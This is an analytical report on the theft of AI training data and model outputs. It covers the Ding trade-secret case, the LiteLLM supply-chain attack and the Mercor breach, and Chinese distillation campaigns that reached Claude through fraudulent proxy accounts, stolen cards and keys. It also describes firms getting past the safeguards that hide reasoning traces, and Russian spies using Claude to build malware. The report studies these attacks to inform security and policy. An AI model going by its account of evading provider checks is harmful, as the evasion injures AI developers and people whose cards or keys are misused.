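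The acquittal doesn't prove that the Chinese government would have gained nothing. Prosecutors told the court that Ding wanted to help two state-controlled entities with a supercomputer and AI chips, and the jury was convinced. Investigators knew who had taken the files, what was in them and what he had told investors, but they could not prove to the judge's satisfaction that he meant to benefit a state, which a criminal court requires beyond reasonable doubt. Security companies don't have to meet that standard when they attribute a phishing campaign, and investigators of TA419 and SweetSpecter have had far less evidence of intent.

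On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. Miller (2026) reports in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* that Ding must also pay nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine. Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

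The State Department nevertheless imposed sanctions on five Chinese entities over the theft on 19 October. One was Ding's company, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology. The others were MiraclePlus, a Beijing firm that invests in start-ups and runs programmes for entrepreneurs, two of its funds, and a business that one of the funds owns. The US government accuses them of taking part in or supporting the theft, and Americans may no longer invest in them or buy significant amounts of their shares or bonds. China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026) repeats the January espionage verdict without mentioning that the judge had overturned it in August. The sanctions don't restore that verdict, because the law behind them covers foreigners who engage in or benefit from significant theft of American trade secrets, and these can be ordinary investors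 as well as intelligence services.

### Policy knowledge, credentials, designs or data

No case here confirms that a Chinese state group stole a training set from an American AI company.

| Case | Who was responsible | What they are known to have obtained |
|---|---|---|
| AI policy experts, 2026 | A "China-aligned" group | Nothing made public |
| OpenAI staff, 2024 | A "suspected China-based" group | Nothing; the company blocked the emails |
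| OpenAI's forum, 2023 | An unidentified hacker; OpenAI blamed no state | Employees' discussions of how its technology works |
| Google, 2022–23 | Linwei Ding, convicted of theft but cleared of economic espionage | More than 2,000 pages on chips and data centres |

None of the four cases is an example of a Chinese state group stealing AI secrets from OpenAI or Google, though an article that puts them together can easily give that impression. There is no public evidence that any group linked to China obtained anything in the cases where investigators blame one. In the cases where someone did take information, nobody has proved a link to a state.

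The lack of a confirmed case is only weak evidence that no such theft has happened. OpenAI kept the forum breach from the public for more than a year, until a newspaper reported it. Spies try not to leave traces, and CrowdStrike has described long intrusions into unnamed North American technology companies, some of which may develop or host AI. A company that discovered the theft of a training set would also have to admit it to the customers and data suppliers whose material was stolen.

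The known targets differ in their access to training data. Policy experts have almost none, but their logins could help in a further attack, since an email from a real expert's account is more convincing than one from an impostor. An AI developer's employees may have access to training data, weights and code, so SweetSpecter's attack could have exposed all three if the emails had got through. It is the only one of the phishing campaigns that could realistically have led to the theft of training data, but there is no evidence of what the group planned to copy.

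Ding's case is stronger evidence that such a theft is feasible. Over roughly eleven months, he used the access his job gave him to move confidential files out of one of the world's largest technology companies. Expert data takes up so little space that an employee with similar access could copy a valuable collection in the same way. Ding took designs for chips and data centres, which fitted his claim to investors that he could build a supercomputer.

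## Breaches of the companies that supply training data

Attackers can also steal expert data from the suppliers that make it. In March 2026 hackers broke into Mercor, one of the largest suppliers, and a gang offered what it said were four terabytes of the company's files for sale. Security firms attribute the attack to criminals, not to China, Russia or any other state, but the files could still have reached a foreign government or developer through a sale.

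### From a security scanner to Mercor

The attack began with LiteLLM, a free library that programmers use to connect their applications to AI services. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) reports 97 million downloads a month. A company that installs a library runs the library's code on its own machines, so anyone who can alter a popular library can run code inside thousands of companies at once. Attacking companies through the software they install is known as a supply-chain attack.

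The hacking group TeamPCP first compromised Trivy, a program that checks software for security flaws. LiteLLM's developers used Trivy on their releases, and they believe the attackers obtained a developer's login details through it. The attackers then uploaded two altered versions of LiteLLM to PyPI, the public site from which programmers download Python libraries. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the upload took place at 10:39 UTC on 24 March, and PyPI blocked both versions about 40 minutes later. LiteLLM was already posting advice about the attack on 25 March, although The Next Web and the first lawsuit against Mercor give its date as 27 March.

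The altered versions searched each machine for passwords and for the digital keys that open databases and cloud accounts. One version ran whenever Python started, even if no program was using LiteLLM. The malware encrypted what it found and sent it to a web address that resembled LiteLLM's own. It didn't collect training data, so someone must have taken Mercor's files in a separate step, probably by logging in with stolen keys, though nobody has publicly explained how that happened.

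At LiteLLM's average rate, users would have downloaded about 90,000 copies in those forty minutes. Many would have been older, safe versions, but Mercor's claim that it was "one of thousands of companies" affected is plausible. The Next Web reports that the Trivy attack also led to a breach of the European Commission, and SANS Internet Storm Center (2026), which tracks attacks, lists a release of data from the drug company AstraZeneca in the same campaign. The victims were so varied that the hackers were probably collecting whatever they could sell, not looking for training data.

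### What Mercor confirmed and what the hackers claimed

Lapsus$, an extortion gang, announced on 30 March that it had Mercor's data. Mercor confirmed a breach the next day, the first victim of the campaign to do so officially, according to SANS Internet Storm Center. It said it had contained the incident and that outside investigators were looking into it, but it did not answer specific questions about the gang's claims (Nolan, 2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*). Researchers at the security firm Wiz think TeamPCP had recently begun working with Lapsus$ and other extortion groups, which would explain how keys stolen by one group led to a sale by another.

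Lapsus$ claimed to have 939 gigabytes of source code, a 211-gigabyte user database, and about three terabytes of video interviews and identity documents. It published samples that appeared to include messages from Slack (an office chat service), internal support tickets, and two videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems. The samples make it likely that someone copied data from Mercor, but they don't show how much. The Next Web writes that Mercor found four terabytes exposed. Other reports attribute that figure to Lapsus$, and Mercor does not appear to have confirmed it.

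Lisa Gill of Hawaii filed a class action against Mercor on 1 April, alleging that the breach had exposed more than 40,000 people to identity theft and fraud. By 23 April Mercor faced at least seven such suits, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mercor Faces Lawsuit Over Data Breach*. The suits allege that the exposed material included interview recordings, facial biometric data and screenshots of workers' computers. Mercor says it strongly disputes "the speculative claims in these lawsuits".

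These suits are not independent evidence of what the hackers took. Gill sued one day after Mercor confirmed the breach, which left little time for anyone to examine the files. Hausfeld, a law firm that filed another of the suits, bases its account in *Mercor Data Breach* on public reporting and allegations in the litigation. According to ClaimDepot's *Mercor Data Breach*, the total number of people affected is not public. The plaintiffs are also mostly concerned with personal information, so the courts may never need to decide whether the hackers took customers' training data.

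| Statement | Who makes it | Support so far |
|---|---|---|
| The LiteLLM attack affected Mercor | Mercor | LiteLLM confirms the altered versions |
| Someone copied about four terabytes | Lapsus$ | Samples, which cover only a small part |
| The breach exposed more than 40,000 people | A lawsuit | No figure from Mercor |
| The files included customers' training data | Unconfirmed reports | Customers' reactions, which are indirect evidence |

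### What the files could reveal about several developers

Meta paused its work with Mercor within days, and a spokesperson later confirmed this to the Wall Street Journal. OpenAI investigated but kept its projects running. The Next Web reports that Anthropic was also investigating, though it had not commented publicly on its exposure, and that Google was assessing the breach.

Meta knew what material it had given Mercor, so its decision to pause their work together is better evidence that something sensitive was at risk than the gang's claims are. But a cautious company might also pause before it knows what the thieves took. Meta still had not resumed the work in July, according to 茄子, and Mercor lost its business with Meta because of the breach, according to the headline of Dina (2026), in *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune*.

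Most other customers seem to have stayed. Mercor's revenue in the first half of 2026 was 70% higher than a year earlier, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were still among its main clients in July. TrustList's *Mercor raises $750 million at a $20 billion valuation* records a large investment after the breach. Perhaps the customers found that little of their material had leaked, or couldn't easily replace Mercor's experts.

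OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta keep their training plans secret from one another, but each has to tell its supplier what data to produce. A thief would need to break into all three companies to steal the plans from them directly, but might find them on the same systems at a supplier all three use. Separate storage and keys for each customer reduce this risk, unless one infected machine holds all the keys.

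A supplier's files can be useful to a competitor in several ways.

| Material | What a competitor could do with it | Evidence that the hackers took it |
|---|---|---|
| Finished questions, answers and rubrics | Train a model on them | None made public |
| Instructions to contractors | Pay other experts to write similar data | Possibly in the messages and tickets |
| Messages about customers' projects | Learn which skills another developer wants to improve | Possibly in the messages and tickets |
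| Mercor's source code | Copy its tools for recruiting and checking work | The gang's claim |
| User records and interviews | Recruit the same experts, or impersonate them | The gang's claim and two sample videos |

Even a short message can show a competitor a weakness in a customer's model and how the customer plans to fix it. For example, a support ticket might ask for 300 more tax questions because the model keeps miscalculating deductions that depend on earlier years. The Next Web argues that training methods are more valuable than datasets because they are harder to replicate. This is partly right, because instructions can be reused to make new data for years. But a thief with only the instructions still has to pay lawyers or doctors to follow them, while finished questions and rubrics already include that work.

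The gang's breakdown of the stolen data has no category for training data, but the 211-gigabyte database could still contain some, because hundreds of thousands of questions and rubrics would take up only a small part of it. The screenshots mentioned in the lawsuits could also show tasks, if Mercor's monitoring software took them while contractors were working.

### Less than a day's pay

In *Data Hacks and the US-China AI Race*, an analysis for the newsletter ChinaTalk, Kannegieter compares the cost of making expert data with the alleged price of the files, which was $1 million for nonexclusive use, meaning that other buyers could get them too. Mercor was paying its contractors more than $1.5 million a day, so the files were allegedly on sale for about two-thirds of a day's pay.

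Mercor's later accounts support the comparison. The company had $614 million in revenue in the first half of 2026 and paid two-thirds of it to contractors, or roughly $2.3 million a day. The asking price would cover less than 11 hours of those payments.

But the comparison sets the price of one collection of files against the cost of everything Mercor's contractors do in a day, and nobody outside knows how much usable data the files contained. At $1.5 million a day, contractors earn about $550 million a year. The value of the stolen data to a buyer is then roughly

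value = f × u × $550 million

where f is the fraction of a year's expert work in the files and u is the fraction of that work the buyer would otherwise have paid for. If the files held 5% of a year's work and a tenth of it was useful, they would be worth about $2.75 million, well above the asking price. If they held only interviews, identity documents and source code, f would be zero, and the contractors' pay would say nothing about their value. Kannegieter makes a similar reservation, writing that contractor costs may exceed the price many times over if the files cover a substantial share of Mercor's projects.

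Even real expert data may be worth much less to a buyer than it cost to make. Developers order questions that their own models get wrong, so another company's model may already answer them correctly or be too weak to learn from them. The buyer would also need people to sort the files and would risk discovery.

The low price is a reason to doubt that the stolen files contained much expert data. A seller who knew they held work worth hundreds of millions of dollars would probably have asked for more than $1 million. But Lapsus$ may not have recognised what it had, may have planned to sell many copies, or may have made the offer mainly to press Mercor for a ransom.

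### Routes from criminals to a foreign state or developer

The breach led to a claim that American training data was now available to China. Kannegieter makes a similar but slightly weaker claim, that developers trying to catch up with the leading American companies, especially Chinese developers, "will surely try" to get the data. The argument relies on American developers' accusations that Chinese companies had copied their models' outputs on a large scale. It is a reasonable argument about motive, but it does not show that a Chinese company obtained the files. OECD's *Supply Chain Attack on LiteLLM Exposes AI Data, Disrupts Industry Partnerships* (2026) also mentions national security risks, but it is a machine-written summary of news reports, so it adds no evidence.

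A Chinese company or government agency could have bought the files directly from the gang, which had offered them for sale. Hackread's *AI Firm Mercor Confirms Breach as Hackers Claim 4TB of Stolen Data* notes that the listing later vanished from the gang's site. The gang might have sold the files, withdrawn the listing during ransom talks, or moved it elsewhere. If it did sell them, no public information identifies the buyer.

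Another criminal could have bought the files and resold them, much as brokers sell harvested transcripts of American models, but there is no public evidence that anyone did. Reports differ on whether Lapsus$ was auctioning the files or selling them nonexclusively. Nonexclusive sales would make resale harder to trace because several people would have copies.

If the gang released the files for free, anyone could get them, including China. SOCRadar's *Ransomware Intelligence* (2026), a security company's tracker, lists Mercor's status as "Data Leaked" and gives 31 May as the date of discovery. This entry is the best evidence for any of the routes, but it is weak because it may refer only to the samples. Journalists and Mercor's competitors could have listed the contents of a full release, but no such list seems to have appeared.

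A second intruder could also have taken the data without announcing it, a possibility Kannegieter raises but calls speculative. The LiteLLM attack makes it somewhat more plausible, because the malware collected keys that TeamPCP could have shared with more than one group. A spy with the same keys would have had no reason to advertise the theft. Investigators might find unexplained logins in Mercor's records, but the company has published no such findings.

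If the files were what Lapsus$ claimed, the data was "available to China" only in the sense that a Chinese buyer, like a buyer from any other country, could have made an offer. There is no public evidence that the files reached China or Russia, or that anyone trained a model on them.

Chinese developers can also buy American expert data legally. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026) repeats a Forbes estimate that the six largest Chinese developers spend about $500 million a year with American data companies. They could easily have afforded the alleged $1 million, which is less than one day of this spending. But they had less reason to risk buying stolen files when they could order new data suited to their own models. This doesn't apply to material about OpenAI's or Anthropic's plans, which no supplier could properly sell them.

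This trade is controversial in the United States. *Top US data companies supplying data to Chinese AI* (King, 2026) quotes Michael McCaul, a Republican congressman who objects to companies selling "our best human expertise" to firms tied to the Chinese military. Mercor's competitors have also criticised the trade. On 4 December, *Миллиардеры ИИ-рынка поссорились из-за Mercor* (Куликова) reported that Mercor's chief executive had confirmed having Chinese customers, but said they made up less than 1% of revenue and rejected accusations that Mercor was helping them copy OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. Mercor is nevertheless planning an office in Asia and looking for customers that include Chinese model developers, according to The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*.

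### The Fireworks AI breach

The best documented breach of a data supplier is Mercor's. A later attack on Fireworks AI, a Californian company that runs freely available AI models for other businesses, shows that a different kind of AI company can also expose its customers. Bot Mutiny's *Fireworks AI Sued Over Uber Driver Data Breach* (2026) summarises a lawsuit filed on 17 November. According to the complaint, Fireworks reported on 6 October that someone had used its internal login details without permission. The intruder had reached keys and other secrets belonging to some customers' accounts, the same kind of material that the LiteLLM malware collected.

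The ride-hailing company Uber was one of those customers. It told state regulators that hackers had used the stolen login details to take drivers' personal information, and notices in three states show that at least 7,870 people were affected. Bureau of AI's *Hackers stole data on thousands of Uber drivers* (2026) adds that Notion, which makes software for notes and documents, said the breach had also exposed some of its customers' data, including conversations with AI.

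There is no sign that the hackers wanted these conversations to train a model, although a developer could use them that way. Fireworks said the evidence pointed to a financially motivated group that steals access to AI models in order to use or sell it. Uber had found no misuse of its drivers' data when it reported the breach.

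## Collecting model outputs to use as training data

The intruders at Fireworks apparently wanted access to AI models to use or resell. AI developers can also benefit from such access, because they can use a model's answers to train another model. American developers and three US government agencies accuse Chinese companies of collecting millions of these answers. This is the best documented way Chinese developers have obtained American training data without permission, and it doesn't involve breaking into a network.

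### How one model learns from another

In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a "teacher", which is usually stronger. The developer first assembles a set of requests, such as programming problems, and sends them to the teacher. It saves the responses, throws out the bad ones and trains the student on the rest. For each saved response, the student receives the request and predicts the teacher's words one token at a time. If the request is x and the teacher's response consists of the tokens y₁ to yₙ, training adjusts the student's weights to reduce

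L = −[log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)]

where each p is the probability that the student gives to the token the teacher actually wrote. With natural logarithms, a token to which the student gives a probability of 0.1 adds about 2.3 to L. If training raises the probability to 0.6, the same token adds only about 0.5. The calculation is the same as in pretraining, but the text comes from a stronger model and not from a web page.

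A developer that owns the teacher model can record the probability the model gave to every alternative token, which makes each example more informative. An outside customer usually gets only the text and needs more examples to compensate.

The most valuable text is often the reasoning trace, the intermediate steps a model writes before its answer. Suppose a model is asked for the original price of a coat that costs $80 after a 20% discount. The bare answer, $100, gives the student model very little to learn from. A trace would add that $80 is 80% of the original price, so the original price is 80 ÷ 0.8. This gives the student many more tokens to predict and shows a method that works for any price and discount. It also breaks the problem into steps easy enough for a weaker model to imitate. Sunny Cheung, an analyst at the Jamestown Foundation in Washington, told Reuters that teaching a model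 the reasoning behind an answer is much harder than getting the right output, according to TechRadar.

Developers therefore often hide the full traces or show customers only a summary. Anthropic says several Chinese companies nevertheless got past its safeguards and obtained traces.

A teacher model can also do work that developers would otherwise pay experts for. DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against rubrics, and Zhipu, another Chinese developer, had Claude write tasks, solutions and tests. Mercor's contractors do much the same work.

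Even a small collection of model outputs can be useful. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation based on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, describes a 2024 experiment at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. The researchers selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translated them with a cheaper OpenAI model and made 10,750 training examples in two languages. They used these to train Qwen2.5-72B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the method is attractive because developers can get repeated use out of one expensive query.

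### Where collecting answers becomes fraud or theft

A company can collect Claude's answers by sending requests, which Anthropic's computers process as they would any customer's, whereas stealing a rubric from Mercor requires getting into a system that stores it. The company collecting answers doesn't obtain Claude's weights or original training data. Whether it has done something wrong depends on how it got access to Claude and what it did with the answers.

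Developers routinely use distillation to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. It is not illegal in itself, as AsiaOne notes, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' outputs to build competing models. A company that ignores this restriction while using an account in its own name is breaking a contract. Anthropic also refuses to sell access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had accused three Chinese companies of violating "corporate law", but in its own statement Anthropic mentioned only its terms of service and regional restrictions.

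Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes how Chinese developers reach Claude through proxy services, which pass on requests while hiding who sent them. The services open thousands of accounts under false identities, which makes this closer to fraud than a breach of contract, because Anthropic would have refused the real customers. They pay with fake or stolen cards and also use stolen access keys, the codes a model provider uses to identify which customer to bill.

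Using a stolen card or key can harm the AI developer and also the cardholder or the business that owns the key, who may have to pay for the requests. The LiteLLM malware collected keys of this general kind, so an ordinary criminal breach could supply keys for a distillation campaign, though no public evidence links the keys stolen in that attack to a Chinese developer. Anthropic calls the accounts in its cases fraudulent but doesn't say how many relied on stolen cards or keys. A developer that buys access through a proxy service may not know how the service pays for it.

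Some proxy services also save their customers' exchanges with American models and sell the transcripts without the customers' knowledge or consent. SenseTime, a Chinese company known for face recognition, used transcripts it had bought from data vendors, according to Anthropic. Such a buyer can obtain Claude's answers without contacting Claude, so closing accounts can't take the data back. Anthropic's logs would contain the original conversations but not the sale. Anthropic may have learned of the purchases because SenseTime used Claude to write its distillation software and to launch and monitor training runs.

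MiniMax, another Chinese developer, set up its own proxy service through a shell company. The service offers models from Anthropic and OpenAI but no Chinese models, not even MiniMax's own. Anthropic infers that the service is meant to collect users' exchanges with the models for training. This is plausible, but MiniMax could also have wanted to make money by selling access that people in China can't buy directly.

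### Anthropic's first accusations

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, published on 23 February 2026, accused three companies of conducting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI (which makes the Kimi models), and just over 150,000 to DeepSeek.

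By comparison, the Olmo team used about 2.3 million worked examples for its reasoning model. MiniMax collected several times that many exchanges, and DeepSeek collected about a fifteenth of the Olmo figure. DeepSeek's collection could still have been useful, since the Shanghai researchers thought 5,000 answers were worth training on.

Anthropic said it had "high confidence" in linking each campaign to a company, based on internet addresses, technical details of the requests and, in some cases, observations by other companies. It traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers and matched details of Moonshot's requests to the public profiles of senior staff. This is much stronger evidence than an internet address in China, although Anthropic hasn't published the underlying records. Anthropic also compared the timing of MiniMax's requests with the company's public product plans. When Anthropic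 released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

The content of the requests is better evidence of their purpose than how quickly the senders switched to new models, because ordinary customers switch too. Anthropic saw similar requests tens of thousands of times through hundreds of accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill. DeepSeek also asked Claude for uncontroversial ways to answer questions about dissidents, party leaders and authoritarian rule. Anthropic thinks DeepSeek wanted to train its own models to steer conversations away from censored subjects, and it is hard to think of another reason for a Chinese developer to collect such answers in bulk.

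OpenAI and Google also reported distillation that month. In written testimony to the House committee on competition with China, Mahmood describes a memo in which OpenAI accused DeepSeek and other Chinese companies of using "sophisticated, multi-stage pipelines" to copy its models' abilities. Google reported an attack involving 100,000 queries to its Gemini model, according to Lawfare. By comparison, the largest campaign that Anthropic later described would have passed 100,000 exchanges in less than an hour at its peak.

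### Seven companies in September

Anthropic's September report covers campaigns by seven Chinese companies that Anthropic had disrupted since February. The daily averages below are calculated from the report's totals and assume activity throughout each period.

| Company | Exchanges | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | Over 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
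| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Zhipu | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |
| SenseTime | No figure | – | – |
| MiniMax | No figure | – | – |

The totals cover different periods, so they can't be compared directly. DeepSeek's total is about half of Moonshot's, but its daily rate was more than three times as high. DeepSeek made about 80 times as many exchanges in those two weeks as Anthropic had attributed to it in February. DeepSeek may have greatly expanded its collection, or Anthropic may have become better at detecting it.

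Alibaba's distillation campaign was the largest Anthropic had measured. At its peak it reached nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or about 850 per account, which is one every 100 seconds, day and night. A single account at this rate might not look suspicious, since a programmer's AI agent can make hundreds of requests in a working day. Thousands of accounts making similar requests are much harder to explain as ordinary use.

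The totals aren't counts of training examples. An agent that fixes one software bug may need dozens of exchanges, and Alibaba also used Claude for its own research and engineering. Most of the 3 million exchanges that Anthropic attributed to Zhipu over ten days in June went into cleaning up material that Zhipu had already collected. Some of Alibaba's accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, and Anthropic doesn't explain how it divided up this shared traffic. But Anthropic's totals also leave out accounts it didn't detect and may leave out transcripts that companies bought. Even if only one in fifty of Alibaba's exchanges became a usable example, Alibaba would have about 3 million examples, more than the Olmo team used.

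Anthropic also says that Alibaba used the traces to help train three versions of its Qwen models, but doesn't explain how it knows this. Alibaba's engineers used Claude to develop their training systems, so they may have revealed their plans in their requests. If so, Anthropic has unusually direct evidence, but outsiders can't check it.

Moonshot and DeepSeek also collected exchanges by passing their own customers' requests to Claude without telling the customers. In one ten-day period, Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests from people who thought they were using Kimi. It showed them Claude's answers and saved at least some of the exchanges for training. Xiaomi, best known for its phones, instead answered customers with its own models, then sent the saved conversations to Claude to produce better training data.

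These customers also lost control of their data, because the conversations that the three companies passed on included names, email addresses and company information. One DeepSeek customer was handling data from a Russian government agency associated with the defence ministry, and the requests that DeepSeek forwarded contained working login details for a government database. A user who Anthropic thinks was probably affiliated with the Chinese military sent surveillance footage of a particular person to Kimi, and Moonshot passed the request to Claude.

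### The joint advisory

On 8 September 2026, the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI published the US government's most detailed public accusation in a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. They accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (the name Zhipu uses abroad) of extracting "billions of tokens across millions of exchanges" since at least late 2024. The companies allegedly targeted Claude, OpenAI's GPT models, Google's Gemini and Grok, from Elon Musk's AI business.

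Billions of tokens of model outputs would be a small amount for pretraining. Ten billion is less than 0.2% of the 5.93 trillion tokens the Olmo team collected for that stage. The outputs are more useful in the later stages, which need far less data.

Alibaba, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Zhipu appear in both the advisory and Anthropic's September report. Anthropic also names Xiaomi and SenseTime, and the agencies also name StepFun. Anthropic left out StepFun even though the agencies, which covered several American developers, say it copied Claude as well. Timing might explain the omission, because the agencies date StepFun's activity to late 2025 and early 2026, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, while Anthropic's September cases begin in February 2026 or later.

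The agencies probably relied on Anthropic for at least part of their account, so the overlap is not fully independent confirmation. Anthropic says it shares its findings with the authorities, and the advisory repeats the detail that MiniMax switched to a new Claude model within 24 hours. The agencies may also have had information from other developers and from their own intelligence work, but outsiders can't tell how much.

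SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that US agencies link DeepSeek's campaign to its V3 and R1 models and list Claude 3.7, GPT-5 and Grok 4 among its targets. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, before any of those three targets was available. Their outputs could have helped train later updates of V3 and R1, but not the original versions.

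The agencies call the original V3's low reported training cost of about $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of data that DeepSeek obtained through distillation. When DeepSeek published the figure, it said that it had excluded earlier research and experiments, so the figure was never the full cost of developing the model. Of the American models on the agencies' list, only the older ones, such as versions of GPT-4, could have contributed to the original V3.

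The agencies also accuse Moonshot of using Claude Fable 5, a more advanced model than Opus, to train its Kimi-K3. Kratsios, of the White House, had already made this accusation, in June according to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* and in July according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn*. Defense One adds that Anthropic made the same accusations in February, but Anthropic's statement that month didn't mention Fable. In September, Anthropic said that one distillation case had involved its most advanced models. The only attempt to distill Fable that it describes is by Zhipu, which wanted the model's hacking skills but gave up because of the safeguards. Zhipu then turned to the older Opus 4.6 and to another American developer's model.

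### What Beijing knew and what it ordered

The agencies say the six companies acted "likely with Chinese government awareness". The government could have been aware of the practice without ordering it, paying for it or receiving the results, and the agencies describe even its awareness only as likely. SecureWorld notes that the advisory contains no direct evidence of state direction or coordination. According to CyberScoop's summary, Beijing tacitly encourages the practice but does not direct it.

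Press reports sometimes go further than the government documents they cover. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) attributed the campaigns to "China-backed actors", but the April White House memorandum it reported on used the phrase "principally based in China", which does not identify a backer.

Reuters found that Chinese policy documents promote distillation in general as a way to spread AI through the economy, but contain no instruction to distil American models. One example is a policy package on AI in manufacturing that eight government agencies published in January 2026, probably the one translated as *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative* from China's industry ministry (MIIT). A factory could follow such a policy by distilling a large Chinese model into a small one that runs on its own machines.

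Some Chinese state institutions use the outputs of American models themselves. In July 2026, Reuters examined papers compiled by the Jamestown Foundation and found that researchers linked to the People's Liberation Army widely used distillation, according to MyJoyOnline. The papers are evidence that parts of the Chinese state want American outputs for training, but not that the army ordered the campaigns by Alibaba or DeepSeek or received the data.

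The forwarded conversations give reason to doubt that the state closely controlled the collection. DeepSeek passed requests to Claude from engineers who were building a police case-management system in China, and Moonshot forwarded the surveillance footage. A government closely supervising the collection would probably not have let companies send police and military material to an American developer. The agencies could still be right that officials knew about the campaigns, since officials could have known about them in general without knowing that this material was being sent.

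### Chinese replies and the question of consent

The Chinese embassy in Washington called the White House's April accusation "pure slander", according to PC Gamer. After the September advisory, embassy spokesperson Liu Chang rejected the accusations as a deliberate attack on Chinese progress in AI. None of the six companies responded to requests for comment, The Next Web reports. An article published by Fudan University in Shanghai treats the dispute as a new round of American technology controls and attributes it to unease about China's progress.

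Chinese officials were more specific in private talks in Chengdu in July. When US Commerce Department officials raised the subject, the Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique. A US official told Reuters that the Chinese side also said it was open to acting against intellectual property theft but made no concrete commitments. Distillation is a standard technique, but that does not answer the accusations about false identities and stolen cards.

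Another objection is that American developers also train on other people's work without consent. CyberScoop points out that artists, authors and media companies are suing several of them. In 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. The American companies therefore can't easily argue that only their Chinese competitors take valuable text without permission. This objection raises a question of fairness, but it doesn't cast doubt on whether the campaigns took place or excuse the use of a stranger's card or access key.

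Hsiao (2026) writes in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* that American developers now build products on Chinese open models. This differs from collecting model outputs because the Chinese companies chose to release the models for others to use, but it shows that useful technology moves in both directions.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in the dispute because it competes with the companies it accuses, and it has long supported restrictions on selling advanced chips to China. In February it argued that distillation campaigns "reinforce the rationale for export controls", because collecting and using outputs at scale also requires chips. But it probably didn't invent the campaigns, since disclosing them meant admitting that thousands of fraudulent accounts got through its checks. Its self-interest is a stronger reason to doubt its claims about the campaigns'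 effects, such as its statement that these companies' apparently rapid progress depends "in significant part" on American models.

### How much distillation explains

Sources disagree on how much Chinese developers gained from distillation. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers large-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. The three agencies call it the core of the companies' development strategy, "not merely a supplement". But two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations told Reuters it was one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design, as AsiaOne reports.

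The size of the campaigns is evidence that the companies thought the outputs were worth collecting. Alibaba, for example, ran thousands of accounts for months. Anthropic says its own experiments produced large improvements in programming, reasoning and agentic tasks with fewer exchanges than these companies collected. The improvements extended beyond the subjects in the training data, as we would expect if the student model had learned general methods from the traces.

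But the number of exchanges doesn't show how much a model improved, and the Olmo team found that more outputs can even make a model worse. Press reports differ on whether distillation makes up for a shortage of chips. TechRadar writes that distillation doesn't need the advanced chips that Washington restricts, because someone else has already paid for the expensive part. That may be true of a small model built for one purpose, but Reuters notes that distillation can't reproduce a leading model's full abilities or remove the need for advanced computing power.

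Public evidence doesn't show that distillation is the main cause of Chinese progress, though it very likely saved Alibaba and DeepSeek time and money. To measure its effect, a developer would have to train the same model twice, once with the American outputs and once without them, and compare the results. Alibaba or DeepSeek could do this, but outsiders don't have their data.

The Shanghai researchers who used o1's answers warned that relying too heavily on distillation could, in the long term, stifle original work in China and leave its developers dependent on breakthroughs by the companies whose models they copy.

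## Attacks attributed to Russia and what they sought

The companies that Anthropic and the US agencies accuse of distillation are all Chinese. In the best documented recent Russian case, spies used an American AI model to help them hack targets, mostly in Ukraine and Europe. They stole a lot of email, as well as software that helps drones interpret what their cameras see.

### The drone vision theft

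In September 2026, Anthropic disclosed that a group it calls GTG-20006 had used Claude to build malware, send phishing emails and sort hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. Anthropic says its attribution is consistent with public reporting linking the group to Russia's Midnight Blizzard. One operator spoke Russian and used the name "JackPoterz".

Anthropic counted more than 20 organisations among the group's targets, including ministries, embassies, think tanks and defence companies. The count includes organisations that the group had only scouted or named in its plans, so fewer may have lost data. The group also pursued people connected to US foreign policy.

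Microsoft (2026) had described part of the same operation in July. It found hackers using hotel Wi-Fi networks to send guests to fake login pages and malware. It identified the hackers as a sub-group of Midnight Blizzard because their methods and victims resembled those of earlier operations. Microsoft thanked Anthropic for helping with its investigation, so the two companies' findings are not fully independent.

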